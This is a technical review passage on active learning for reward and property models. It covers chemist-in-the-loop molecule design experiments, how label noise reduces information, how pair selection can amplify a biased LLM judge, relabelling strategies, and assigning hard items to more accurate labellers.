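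Nahal and colleagues compared EPIG, uncertainty sampling, greedy sampling (the highest predicted scores) and random choice. EPIG's targets were the 1,000 highest-scoring molecules in the pool. Uncertainty sampling used the variance among the trees' predictions, or the entropy for a yes-or-no property. Each round had five batches of labels, and they retrained the forest after each one.

### Two tasks with simulated chemists

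The first task was to generate molecules with a penalised LogP between 2 and 4. LogP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and the penalties lower the value for molecules that are hard to make or contain large rings. A formula gives the true value and can serve as the oracle. The forest started with 250 labelled molecules, and its predictions for 600 others correlated with the true values at 0.72.

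The second task was to generate molecules that are active against DRD2, a dopamine receptor, with a separate predictive model as the oracle. The forest started with 240 molecules, 62 of them active, from only two scaffolds. Nahal and colleagues kept this set narrow to imitate the start of a drug project. In a harder version, the molecules also had to be drug-like and inactive against hERG, a heart channel linked to dangerous rhythms. Only the DRD2 predictor learned from the new labels.

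The simulated chemist reported the oracle's value plus random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 for LogP and 0.3 for DRD2 activity, which the oracle measures from 0 to 1. Each setting had ten runs. The table shows the average gap between predicted and oracle values for the final high-scoring molecules, with ten labels per batch.

| Selection rule | LogP | DRD2 alone | DRD2 with other goals |
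|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| EPIG | 1.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Greedy | 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Random | 1.91 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

New labels reduced the error in every column, but the best way to choose them depended on the task. On LogP, EPIG significantly outperformed random choice (p = 0.0002) but not uncertainty or greedy sampling. On DRD2 alone, uncertainty sampling had the lowest error, and EPIG and random choice did not differ significantly in the overall test (p = 0.9999). With several goals, random choice and EPIG did best under heavy noise. In the overall test, random choice significantly outperformed greedy and uncertainty sampling, while EPIG did not differ significantly from any other rule.

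The published p-values may be too small. For DRD2 alone, Nahal and colleagues report an F statistic of 19.87 with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom. That would give a p-value of about $10^{-7}$, but they report about $10^{-12}$. One possible reason is that the test treated several measurements from the same run as independent.

The averages and standard deviations over the ten runs allow a rough check of whether these leads could be due to chance. On LogP, EPIG's lead over random choice in the table is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On DRD2 alone, random choice led EPIG by about four standard errors at this noise level, although the two were equal in the overall test. With several goals, random choice clearly beat greedy sampling, but it led uncertainty sampling by only about one standard error.

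Random choice may have done well on DRD2 because the first predictor was so inaccurate. Without new labels, its average error on the molecules it rated highly was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these molecules were probably false positives, so labelling almost any of them would correct a mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first LogP predictor was also inaccurate, yet random choice was much less consistent than the other rules on LogP. The standard deviation of its error between runs was 0.50, against about 0.2 for the others.

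Although uncertainty sampling had the lowest error on DRD2 alone, Nahal and colleagues chose EPIG for the human trial, partly because its molecules were more drug-like and easier to make. The evidence for these two advantages is mixed. On a drug-likeness scale from 0 to 1, EPIG's molecules averaged 0.60, compared with 0.54 for uncertainty sampling and 0.50 for random choice, but the lead over uncertainty sampling could be due to chance. On a measure of how hard molecules are to make, EPIG averaged 3.58 and uncertainty sampling 3.63, a negligible difference. Molecules generated without new labels were easier to make than either, at 3.36.

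A low prediction error also doesn't guarantee useful molecules. On LogP, rewarding the generator for staying close to the predictor's original training molecules gave the lowest error and required no new labels, but it severely limited the chemistry the generator could explore. On DRD2, active learning had a lower error than rewarding this closeness, pretraining the generator on the predictor's data, or recalibrating the predictor's probabilities.

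### Noise, batch size and the timing of questions

Nahal and colleagues tested noise with standard deviations of 0, 1 and 5 on LogP, and of 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on DRD2 alone. New labels still helped as the noise increased. At the highest noise level on LogP, a molecule with a true value of 3 would get a label within the target range only 16% of the time. Such labels can still help because their errors average out. The mean of 25 labels has a standard error of 1, and a forest can combine the labels of similar molecules.

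For DRD2, the noise can be converted into a flip rate if a score of 0.5 separates active from inactive labels, as it did in the human trial. For a molecule with an oracle score of 0, the flip rate is about 5% when the standard deviation is 0.3, and 24% when it is 0.7. For a borderline molecule with a score of 0.4, it is 37% at a standard deviation of 0.3. Uncertainty sampling had the lowest error on DRD2 alone at that noise level, although it might be expected to suffer most from these flips because borderline molecules tend to split the trees' votes.

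Batch size mattered most for random choice. Nahal and colleagues tried batches of 10, 20 and 30, giving 50, 100 or 150 labels per round. On LogP, random choice did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, so the table above shows random choice at its weakest on that task. On both tasks, even batches of 10 improved the predictor over time.

The prediction error fell sharply each time new labels arrived, then rose again as the generator moved into areas that the labels didn't cover. Nahal and colleagues tried intervals of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 generator steps between labelling sessions. An interval of 250 steps worked best on LogP. They suggest that 150 steps gave the generator too little time to respond to the new predictor, while 500 or 1,000 could have taken it beyond what the predictor had learned. All four intervals worked about equally well on DRD2, so 250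 steps isn't a general rule. They recommend three to five rounds as a starting point, depending on the quality of the initial data and the evaluators' expertise.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022), found a clearer benefit from selection. It also used DRD2 activity, but the candidates came from a fixed database of 275,768 molecules. The reward model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a molecule's activity from that of similar molecules and estimates its own uncertainty. It started with ten random molecules and received 200 more labels from a simulated chemist, five at a time. REINVENT then trained on the finished reward model, and the oracle scored 1,024 of the molecules REINVENT generated.

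Sundin and colleagues compared random, uncertainty and greedy sampling with Thompson sampling. Without noise, Thompson sampling significantly outperformed the other three. It needed fewer than 70 labels to reach an average oracle score of 0.6, and fewer than 170 to get close to 0.8. Greedy sampling did no better than random sampling. With a noise standard deviation of 0.15, Thompson sampling took up to 110 labels to reach 0.6 but was still significantly better than the rest. At 0.30 it took up to 190, and the four methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.109).

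Selection may have helped more in the earlier study because the candidates came from a large database, where random molecules are less relevant than those the generator has just made. Sundin and colleagues also measured the quality of the generated molecules instead of prediction error, which suits a rule that favours high rewards. Nahal and colleagues didn't test Thompson sampling, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold in a pool of molecules that all have high predicted scores.

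Sundin and colleagues also compared selection rules when the reward function had a known form. The score combined seven simple properties, such as molecular weight, and labels were needed only to determine the desirable range of each. After 220 yes-or-no answers from a simulated chemist, the generated molecules had improved under every rule, and the rules didn't differ significantly (p = 0.196). With so few unknown quantities, randomly chosen molecules may be informative enough.

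### Three chemists and a reworded question

Nahal and colleagues ran the human trial on the version of the DRD2 task with several goals. Three chemists each judged 50 molecules per round, in batches of ten, for three rounds. They worked in *Metis*, an interface that collects feedback and returns it to a molecule generator. Metis highlighted the fragments of each molecule that raised or lowered its predicted activity, and showed similar molecules known to be active.

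The chemists answered with a slider from 0% to 100%. An answer below 50% labelled the molecule "inactive", with a weight of 100% minus the slider value. An answer of 40% therefore had a weight of 0.6, and an answer of 0% had full weight. This avoids a problem in the published retraining formula, which would give a firm rejection almost no weight.

The weighting still gives doubtful answers too much influence. The slider started at 50%, and chemists could leave it there if they had no opinion. A label from an untouched slider would then have half the weight of a completely confident one. Twice the slider's distance from 50% would be a more sensible weight, since it would be zero for no opinion and one for certainty.

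As written, the formula also averages the old and new data separately, so with 240 original molecules and ten new ones, a fully confident new label counts as much as 24 old ones. This lets a small batch change the predictor quickly, but it also magnifies any mistakes the chemist makes.

The table shows averages for the 500 molecules with the highest overall scores in each run. In the last column, lower scores mean that molecules are easier to make.

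| Labels from | Predicted activity | Oracle activity | Prediction error | Drug-likeness | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 3.04 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 2.82 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 3.08 |

The prediction error fell from 0.42 to 0.25 with the first chemist's labels, 0.32 with the second's and 0.10 with the third's, but only the third's led to much more active molecules. With the first chemist, the gap between average predicted and oracle activity shrank by 0.18, of which 0.13 came from lower predictions and 0.05 from more active molecules. With the second, the whole reduction came from lower predictions. With the third, 0.24 of the 0.33 reduction came from more active molecules. These molecules scored worse on avoiding hERG activity (0.82 instead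 of 0.91), but their overall oracle score rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

The first two chemists misunderstood what they were supposed to judge. The interface asked, "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?" The first, who had never worked on DRD2, took this as a question about how promising the molecule was as the start of a drug project, and favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. The second, also unfamiliar with the target, didn't fully understand that the aim was to check the activity predictions. For both chemists, the generator's molecules became easier to make, so the predictor did learn something from their labels, but not mainly about DRD2 activity.

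Before the third chemist began, Nahal and colleagues reworded the question to ask how much the chemist agreed with the prediction that the molecule would bind to DRD2. This chemist understood the task and judged the molecules by comparing them with known active ones, while also considering drug-likeness. Nahal and colleagues attribute the better result to this clearer understanding. But the third chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry than the other two, so the trial can't separate the effect of the wording from that of expertise. Giving both versions of the question to several chemists with similar experience would separate the two effects.

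The misunderstanding also shows how human errors can differ from the simulated noise. Random errors average out over many labels, but a chemist who consistently prefers molecules that are easy to make will push the predictor in the same direction, and more labels would only make it more confident. In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues break down chemists' like-or-dislike answers to infer the reasoning behind them. If an experimenter used such a model and found that a chemist's answers depended mainly on ease of synthesis, they could clarify the question before retraining the predictor.

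The human trial is evidence that expert feedback helps, but it can't show whether choosing the molecules with EPIG helped, because EPIG was the only rule used and the control run received no labels. Labels on 150 random molecules might have worked just as well, as they did in the simulations with several goals.

The trial was also small. All three chemists co-authored the paper, and each completed only one run. The p-values for the fall in prediction error are as low as $10^{-250}$, but they were calculated by treating the 500 molecules from each run as separate observations. They are evidence that the molecules in these runs differ, but they don't establish that another run or another chemist would produce the same difference.

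In the human test by Sundin and colleagues, a medicinal chemist who was also a co-author labelled 100 molecules selected by Thompson sampling in each of three runs. The average oracle activity of the generated molecules rose from 0.18 to 0.52, but results varied widely between runs. In the best run, activity rose from 0.33 to 0.85, while in another it didn't improve, which Sundin and colleagues attribute to poor initial data. The chemist found the molecules in the best run easier to evaluate because more of them were active. A rule that selects promising molecules may therefore also get more reliable labels, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a simulation with equal noise for every molecule.

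### Other labels and other ways to use chemists

Later work on active learning for molecules has often used labels from sources other than chemists. *E-GuARD* applies random, greedy and EPIG selection to pools from a newer version of REINVENT to detect compounds that interfere with laboratory tests. Its selection formula can also include an evaluation score from a simulated human. *MolProphecy* uses ChatGPT in place of a chemist to supply knowledge about molecules, and includes a small test in which medicinal chemists reviewed and corrected the results.

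*Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chemist with physical simulations of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The method groups the generated molecules into clusters and selects the highest-scoring ones from each, up to 100 per round. Simulating about 5,500 molecules took some 46,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight per molecule, but the Frontier supercomputer finished a batch of 100 in 50 minutes. Nahal and colleagues had turned to chemists because laboratory tests and physical simulations were too slow for immediate feedback. For binding strength, that reason no longer applies to a group with a supercomputer, although simulations also have errors.

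Labelling generated molecules can greatly improve a predictor even without an uncertainty-based criterion. *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025) retrained its predictor on quantum-mechanical calculations for newly generated molecules, which reduced the prediction error on generated molecules by a factor of up to 19. This supports the pattern in the DRD2 simulations, where labelling the generator's current output reduced the error whichever rule selected the molecules.

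EPIG has looked better on fixed datasets. *Molecular property prediction using pretrained-BERT and Bayesian active learning* compares it with BALD and random choice on two toxicity datasets, and reports that EPIG selected the most useful molecules. As in the study by Sundin and colleagues, the candidates didn't come from a generator already being optimised for high scores.

Choosing what to label based on one property can make a dataset less useful for predicting others. In *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*, Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026) selected materials on which two kinds of model disagreed about a single property. Averaged over the labelling process, prediction error was 6.64% lower than with random choice for that property, but 2.33% higher for properties not used in the selection. Selecting for diversity as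 well reduced or removed this increase. Drug projects could face the same problem if they reuse molecules selected for DRD2 activity to train a predictor of another property, such as toxicity.

Some recent tools need no acquisition criterion because chemists decide where to intervene. In *PegaPlus* (Fährrolfes, Sieg and colleagues, 2026), a chemist drags molecules between groups on a map, and the model updates the other groupings after each move. In tests with simulated corrections, this took half as many steps as sorting by hand. *GEMS* (2026) lets chemists directly control an evolutionary search for new molecules, instead of using their answers to train a scoring function. Such tools can use a chemist's knowledge of which molecules matter, but a chemist may not notice the molecules on which the model is confidently wrong.

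## How noisy labels change the benefit

Label noise lowers the value of every label, whether an active learning criterion or a random baseline chose the candidate. It reduces the criterion's advantage over random selection most when experts are most likely to mislabel the candidates the criterion prefers.

### Five kinds of noise

An expert may choose answer B even though answer A has the higher true reward. The table lists five possible reasons and what a reward model would learn from a very large number of labels affected by each.

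| Kind of noise | Example | What the reward model learns in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | A careful expert sometimes prefers the slightly worse of two close answers | The correct reward difference |
| Uniform flips | An expert clicks the wrong button on 5% of pairs, whatever they contain | The right order, with the gap understated |
| Hard-case errors | An expert can't follow a long proof and guesses | The right order on easy pairs and very little about hard ones |
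| Differences between annotators | Half the experts want short answers and half want long ones | The average preference of whoever did the labelling |
| Systematic bias | Every expert favours confident wording | The biased preference, with growing confidence |

The Bradley–Terry model includes choice noise, and the frequency of that noise indicates the size of the reward gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from this model, and 33.6% differed from the choice a noiseless judge would make. The paper's predicted relationship between labels and performance still held, although the fit was slightly worse. The 5% to 15% of mistaken labels in the simulations by Zhou and Biyik were also choice noise, so BALD's success there isn't evidence that it can handle other kinds of noise.

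Hard-case errors are mistakes beyond those the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. For example, if one proof is valid and another is worthless, the gap in reward is large and the formula predicts few mistakes, but an expert who can't follow either proof will still choose almost at random.

### How often labellers agree

How often labellers agree depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and two people gave the same answer only 56.0% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a response had broken a specific rule, and pairs of labellers agreed on 88.9% of cases. A detailed protocol can also raise agreement on comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose from four labels and all gave the same one to 70 of 100 items.

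Even experts can disagree on labels. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's views (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). A reward model trained on both kinds of rating would therefore receive much noisier labels for endorsement than for soothing.

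Suppose that every pair has a clear right answer and that each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. An agreement rate of 88.9% then implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 6%, and 56% implies about 33%.

The 56% agreement could also arise without any mistakes. If 67% of people prefer one argument in every pair and 33% prefer the other, two people will agree 56% of the time. Asking the same people again after a delay would help distinguish careless mistakes from differences in taste, because someone with a stable minority preference will repeat their answer, while someone who clicked carelessly often won't.

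Agreement with a majority vote looks better than agreement between individuals because voting removes some of the noise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the language-model judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters compared each pair of dementia-care dialogues, a language-model judge matched the majority on 81.3% of 400 comparisons. Neither figure shows that the judge is more reliable than a person.

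### What a flip rate does to information

Let $p$ be the probability that an expert would choose A, and let the recorded label be the opposite of that choice with probability $\varepsilon$. A recorded vote for A is either a correctly recorded choice of A or a flipped choice of B, so its probability is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

Flips pull every probability towards one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.69 and a probability of 0.12 becomes 0.31.

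The information that a label carries about the reward difference $d$ is the squared slope of $\tilde p$ with respect to $d$, divided by the variance of the label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Flips multiply this slope by $1-2\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}$$

When $p$ is one half, this equals $(1-2\varepsilon)^2/4$, compared with $1/4$ for a clean label. A flip rate of 10% therefore leaves 64% of the information, a rate of 25% leaves 25%, and a rate of 40% leaves 4%. At these rates, it takes about 1.6, 4 and 25 noisy labels, respectively, to provide as much information as one clean label.

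If two labellers independently mislabel clear-cut pairs at rate $\varepsilon$, their agreement rate $a$ satisfies $2a - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2$. So $2a - 1$ is a quick estimate of the share of information that survives the noise. If all disagreement comes from these errors, the share is 78% for the rule violations in *EUDAIMONIA* and 12% for the arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*.

Noisy labels remove a larger share of the information from pairs with a predictable outcome. At a flip rate of 10%, a pair with $p = 0.95$ keeps only 25% of its information, compared with 64% for a pair with $p = 0.5$. A vote for the unlikely answer would normally be strong evidence that the reward model is wrong, but at this flip rate it is more likely to be a recording error.

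BALD falls by a similar factor. The table shows the effect of label flips on the split pair (2, 2, −2, −2) and the uneven pair (3, 1, 1, −1) from the four-pair example.

| Pair | No flips | 25% flips on both pairs | 25% flips on the split pair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Uneven | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Uniform label flips shrink both scores but keep their order, so the criterion should still choose the split pair. D-optimal design behaves similarly in the earlier example with a length pair and an accuracy pair. With 25% of labels flipped, the accuracy pair still ranks first, but its advantage falls from about 3.5 times to 1.5 times.

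If experts make mistakes only on the split pair, a flip rate of about 15% makes the two pairs equally valuable to label, and a higher rate makes the uneven pair more valuable. An ordinary BALD calculation doesn't account for these mistakes, so it would still score the split pair 0.33 and the uneven pair 0.15.

Uniform label flips hurt random selection as well as active learning. If flips multiply the number of labels both methods need by the same factor, active learning should still save about the same share of labels. The performance gap between them at a fixed label budget can widen or narrow, because flips leave both at an earlier point on their learning curves.

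These calculations assume that the reward model's training accounts for the flips. Without a correction, a flip rate of 25% makes a true reward gap of 3 look like 0.98 and a gap of 6 look like 1.09. No gap can appear larger than 1.10, so the reward model will underestimate how much better an excellent answer is than a poor one.

### A test with errors on hard cases

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested whether labelling errors on difficult examples remove the advantage of uncertainty sampling. Uy used three public two-class datasets covering breast tumours, banknotes, and particle showers recorded by the MAGIC telescope. A logistic regression model started with 20 correct labels and received five more labels at a time, up to 120. Uy compared uncertainty sampling with random choice over 100 paired runs at average noise rates from 0 to 30%.

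To simulate hard cases, Uy trained a separate random forest on clean labels and made label errors more likely where the forest's predictions were close to 50/50. Every example's error rate was below 45%, and the average across the pool matched that of the uniform flips. Because this measure of difficulty was fixed and didn't depend on the logistic regression, both methods faced the same errors and could be compared fairly.

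In Uy's experiments with clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised average balanced accuracy over the learning curve by 1.45 percentage points on banknotes, 1.77 on breast tumours and 1.09 on the telescope data. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight. Breast tumours was the only dataset on which hard-case errors reduced this advantage more than uniform flips did. The additional loss there was between 0.84 and 1.26 points at six of the eight noise rates, or roughly half to 70% of the clean-label advantage. The other two datasets had no significant additional loss at any rate.

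The mean advantage over the whole curve never fell below zero, even at 30% noise, but the advantage could still disappear by the end. On breast tumours with 30% hard-case errors, uncertainty sampling finished 0.24 points behind random choice, well within the margin of error.

Uncertainty sampling could lose its advantage because it collects more wrong labels or because a wrong label does more damage near the decision boundary. To separate these explanations, Uy measured the share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had collected, then ran it again with labels flipped uniformly at random at that rate. Errors concentrated on hard cases did not do significantly more damage than uniform flips on any dataset. On the telescope data, they did less, by 1.38 points at a 10% noise rate and 1.89 points at 15%. Uy doesn't explain this result, but it may be that errors on easy examples do the most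 damage. A wrong label produces a correction almost twice as large when the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% as when it gives it 50%.

In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) report a less favourable result for image classification, where uncertainty sampling beat random choice with clean labels but did worse than random choice with moderate noise. Deep networks can memorise wrong labels, whereas Uy's regression model was much simpler, and Uy retuned its regularisation strength at every budget. A reward model that trains only a small head on frozen features may behave more like the regression, and one that fine-tunes every layer may behave more like the deep network, but neither study tested this.

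Uy's result therefore isn't enough to tell how reward models respond to noise. The experiment used labels for single examples with known classes instead of comparisons between outputs, and a formula generated the label errors. It also started with 20 labels guaranteed to be correct, and no generator changed the pool of examples. Human preference labels can be noisier than the noisiest labels tested, and it may be less clear which answer is correct.

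On the telescope data, whether uncertainty sampling helped also depended on the metric. With clean labels, it was 1.12 points ahead on balanced accuracy but 2.21 points behind on average precision, which measures how well the model ranks examples. When the model could wrongly accept only 10% of background events, uncertainty sampling lowered the detection rate for real signals by 9.23 points. A generator learns from differences in reward among its outputs, so a reward model that gets more close calls right could still be worse for training if it ranks outputs less well overall.

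Results on human preference data are somewhat encouraging. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule concentrates on close calls, yet it still did best on recorded human choices. But each pair in that dataset has one fixed label, so their 50 runs vary the split between training and test pairs, not the label noise. Zhou and Biyik, however, found no benefit from selection with crowd-sourced labels from people with different preferences.

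### How selection can amplify a biased judge

A judge's biases favour the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, so they may balance out across a representative sample of pairs. Selecting which pairs to label can upset that balance.

Suppose answer A is more accurate in every pair, and people prefer it 70% of the time. A language-model judge biased toward longer answers picks A 90% of the time when A is longer and 50% when it is shorter. In a random sample, each case makes up half the pairs, so the judge picks A 70% of the time, just as people do. A reward model whose only feature is accuracy will learn the correct weight of 0.85 from its labels.

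Now suppose the criterion takes 80% of its labels from pairs in which A is longer, perhaps because those answers have more unusual features. The judge then prefers A 82% of the time and the learned weight rises to 1.52, even though the judge's behaviour on each pair hasn't changed.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* expresses this effect as

$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{reference}} + \mathbb{E}\left[(\omega - 1)\,\delta\,X\right]$$

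Here $\delta$ is the judge's probability of choosing A minus the human probability, $X$ is the difference between the answers' features, and $\omega$ is how many times more common a pair is among the selected labels than in the reference sample. The average on the right is over the reference sample. The quantity $b$, the average of $\delta X$, measures how strongly the judge's errors push the reward model in each direction. In the example, $b$ is zero in the reference sample. Selection sets $\omega$ to 1.6 for pairs in which A is longer and 0.4 for the rest, so $b$ is 0.12 among the selected labels, the same as the rise from 70% to 82%. Checking a judge against people on a random sample therefore doesn't guarantee that its labels won't bias the reward model when the pairs are selected.

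The paper corrects for the judge's bias by modeling it together with the human reward. The judge's log-odds of choosing A are $X^\top\theta + W^\top a$, where $\theta$ holds the weights of the human reward, $W$ describes features that may sway the judge, and $a$ measures how strongly they do. If the more accurate answer is also longer in every selected pair, the effects of accuracy and length on the judge's votes can't be separated, so the votes provide no usable information about accuracy. The two effects can be separated if the longer answer is the less accurate one in half of the pairs.

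The paper's selection rule, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, subtracts the information lost to this confusion:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

$A$ is the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ is the information about the judge's bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. The rule then gives most weight to reward errors that would change the generator's behaviour, as Han and colleagues' rule does.

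The researchers tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and on archived votes from 17 language-model judges. Each test combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Every selection rule in the table used the same bias correction afterwards, so the rules differed only in which pairs they chose. Regret here is the loss from using a generator based on the learned reward, measured against a reference reward fitted to separate human votes.

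| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Entropy sampling did worse than collecting no new labels. One possible reason is that it favors close pairs, where a biased judge has the most influence. If a judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the longer answer, that answer wins a tied pair 69% of the time instead of 50%. If the longer answer's reward is already higher by 4, its chance of winning rises only from 98% to 99%. But using just the human labels produced an even higher regret of 18.25, so the learned rewards may have been fragile for other reasons too.

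D-optimal design, which ignores the judge's bias when it selects pairs, achieved most of the improvement over random selection. The adjusted rule reduced regret by a further 19% and beat D-optimal design in 12 of 15 splits of the data. The practical effect is uncertain, because the adjusted rule was only 0.05 points more accurate on human choices than random selection.

The method also requires estimating which features sway the judge. In the Chatbot Arena test, these estimates came from 8,575 earlier comparisons that both people and judges had labelled, more than eight times the largest budget of new judge labels. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind, a rule that ignored the overlap did better than the adjusted rule when earlier comparisons were scarce. The two rules did about equally well when there were as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and the adjusted rule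 did better when there were twice as many. A field with few expert labels may not have enough to estimate a judge's biases this well.

### Modelling noise in the criterion

If the flip rate is known, the simplest correction is to replace $p$ with $\tilde p$ in both the reward model's loss and the acquisition criterion. The table of flips shows the lower BALD scores that result. With a separate flip rate for each kind of candidate, the criterion could rank the uneven pair above the split pair when experts find the split pair harder to label.

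Those rates are difficult to estimate. The reward model's uncertainty about a pair is an unreliable proxy for how hard experts find it, because that uncertainty may be epistemic. In that case, a criterion that used the proxy would avoid the labels that would most improve the reward model.

Several votes on the same pair provide more direct evidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model to predict both an average reward and how much that reward varies. In its simulations, ten annotators voted on each pair, and the model learned from the share of votes for each answer. Ten votes can help distinguish a pair that divides people evenly from one with a clear winner, but ordinary preference learning uses only one judgement per pair. The simulations tested how well the model learned but did not test whether its variance estimates improved selection.

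### Repeat labels or new ones

With a fixed budget, every repeat label takes the place of a label on a new pair. If each label on a clear-cut pair is wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to about 16%. But when a pair is close, a three-vote majority contains only 2.25 times as much information as a single label, while the three separate votes contain three times as much. Training on all the votes is therefore better than keeping only the winner. Three labels on different pairs would usually be better still, because they would also cover more features.

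This favours new labels when errors are uniform and training accounts for them. Repeat labels become more useful when the program can identify labels that are probably wrong, or when the model would otherwise memorise them. Forhad and Shi tested this by using part of a fixed budget to have the same noisy annotator relabel examples. Their program looks for labels close to a decision boundary and labels that conflict with those of similar examples. It gives more weight to closeness to the boundary early on and more to conflicts later.

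The experiments used four image datasets with a label error rate of 30%. On handwritten digits, targeted relabelling eventually reached 95% accuracy, compared with 88% for random relabelling. A harder test used systematic errors, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. The table shows accuracy at two stages of that test and includes results for ActiveLab, an earlier method for choosing what to relabel.

| How the program spent its budget | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Accuracy after 50 rounds |
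|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 47.87% | 70.14% |
| Some random relabelling | 58.36% | 74.21% |
| ActiveLab | 72.77% | 83.67% |
| Forhad and Shi's method | 68.17% | 84.86% |

Relabelling clearly helped, but the new method was behind ActiveLab halfway through and finished only 1.2 points ahead. When the error rate was 10%, the relabelling methods performed about equally well.

Forhad and Shi also argue theoretically that repeated relabelling guarantees fewer errors, but their argument uses a Poisson formula for the chance of making exactly $k$ mistakes, which is not the chance that the latest label is wrong. If an annotator is wrong 30% of the time and each new answer replaces the old one, randomly chosen labels will still be wrong 30% of the time after relabelling. The gain has to come from targeting labels that are more likely to be wrong. If 60% of the labels that the program flags are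 wrong, relabelling each one once would halve the errors among them.

Targeting creates a problem for preferences that doesn't arise with digits, because a surprising preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose experts prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If every vote for B triggers a second vote that replaces it, 93% of the final labels will favour A, and the reward model will learn a gap of about 2.6. Keeping both votes avoids this distortion, because 73% of all the votes will still favour A.

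Repeat questions also can't correct a consistent misunderstanding, such as the first two chemists' reading of the question.

### Sending hard cases to better labellers

Another option is to keep one label per candidate but choose who provides it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats choosing the annotator and choosing the comparison as parts of the same design problem, and describes methods that ask the annotator whose expertise should be most useful.

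In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) propose sending the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers. Their rule is for classification problems in which each labeller has a known accuracy and can label a limited number of items. They prove that it minimises the highest error rate on any item, assuming that errors become more likely as the model's entropy rises and less likely as the labeller's accuracy rises.

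For example, suppose the error rate on an item is its entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus the labeller's accuracy. One labeller is 95% accurate, another is 80% accurate, and each can label two items. The items have entropies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The highest error rate on any item is 12% if the more accurate labeller takes the two most uncertain items, and 20% if the other labeller takes them.

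The full method, OLAS, also limits the expected error rate. With a limit of 10%, it would skip the item with an entropy of 0.6, because the less accurate labeller would get it wrong 12% of the time. It would then give that labeller the item with an entropy of 0.4 and look further down the list for another item.

Minimising the highest error rate isn't always the best use of an expert. Suppose a specialist is wrong on 45% of very hard pairs and 5% of moderately hard ones, while a generalist is wrong on 50% and 25%. A label with error rate $\varepsilon$ retains about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of the information in a clean label. With one pair of each kind, minimising the highest error rate sends the very hard pair to the specialist, and the two labels together retain 0.26 of the information in one clean label. Giving the specialist the moderately hard pair instead retains 0.81, even though the generalist's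 label on the very hard pair is random. The specialist should get the pairs where their advantage over the generalist is greatest, which may not be the hardest ones.

Ahadi and colleagues compared OLAS with seven other methods on five public datasets, then tested it on music genres labelled by a crowd and on warranty claims at Ford, where several of the researchers work. They report that OLAS had the highest or close to the highest accuracy in most settings. In the tests with simulated errors, the error rate rose with the model's entropy, as OLAS assumes, so the music and warranty data are a more independent check.

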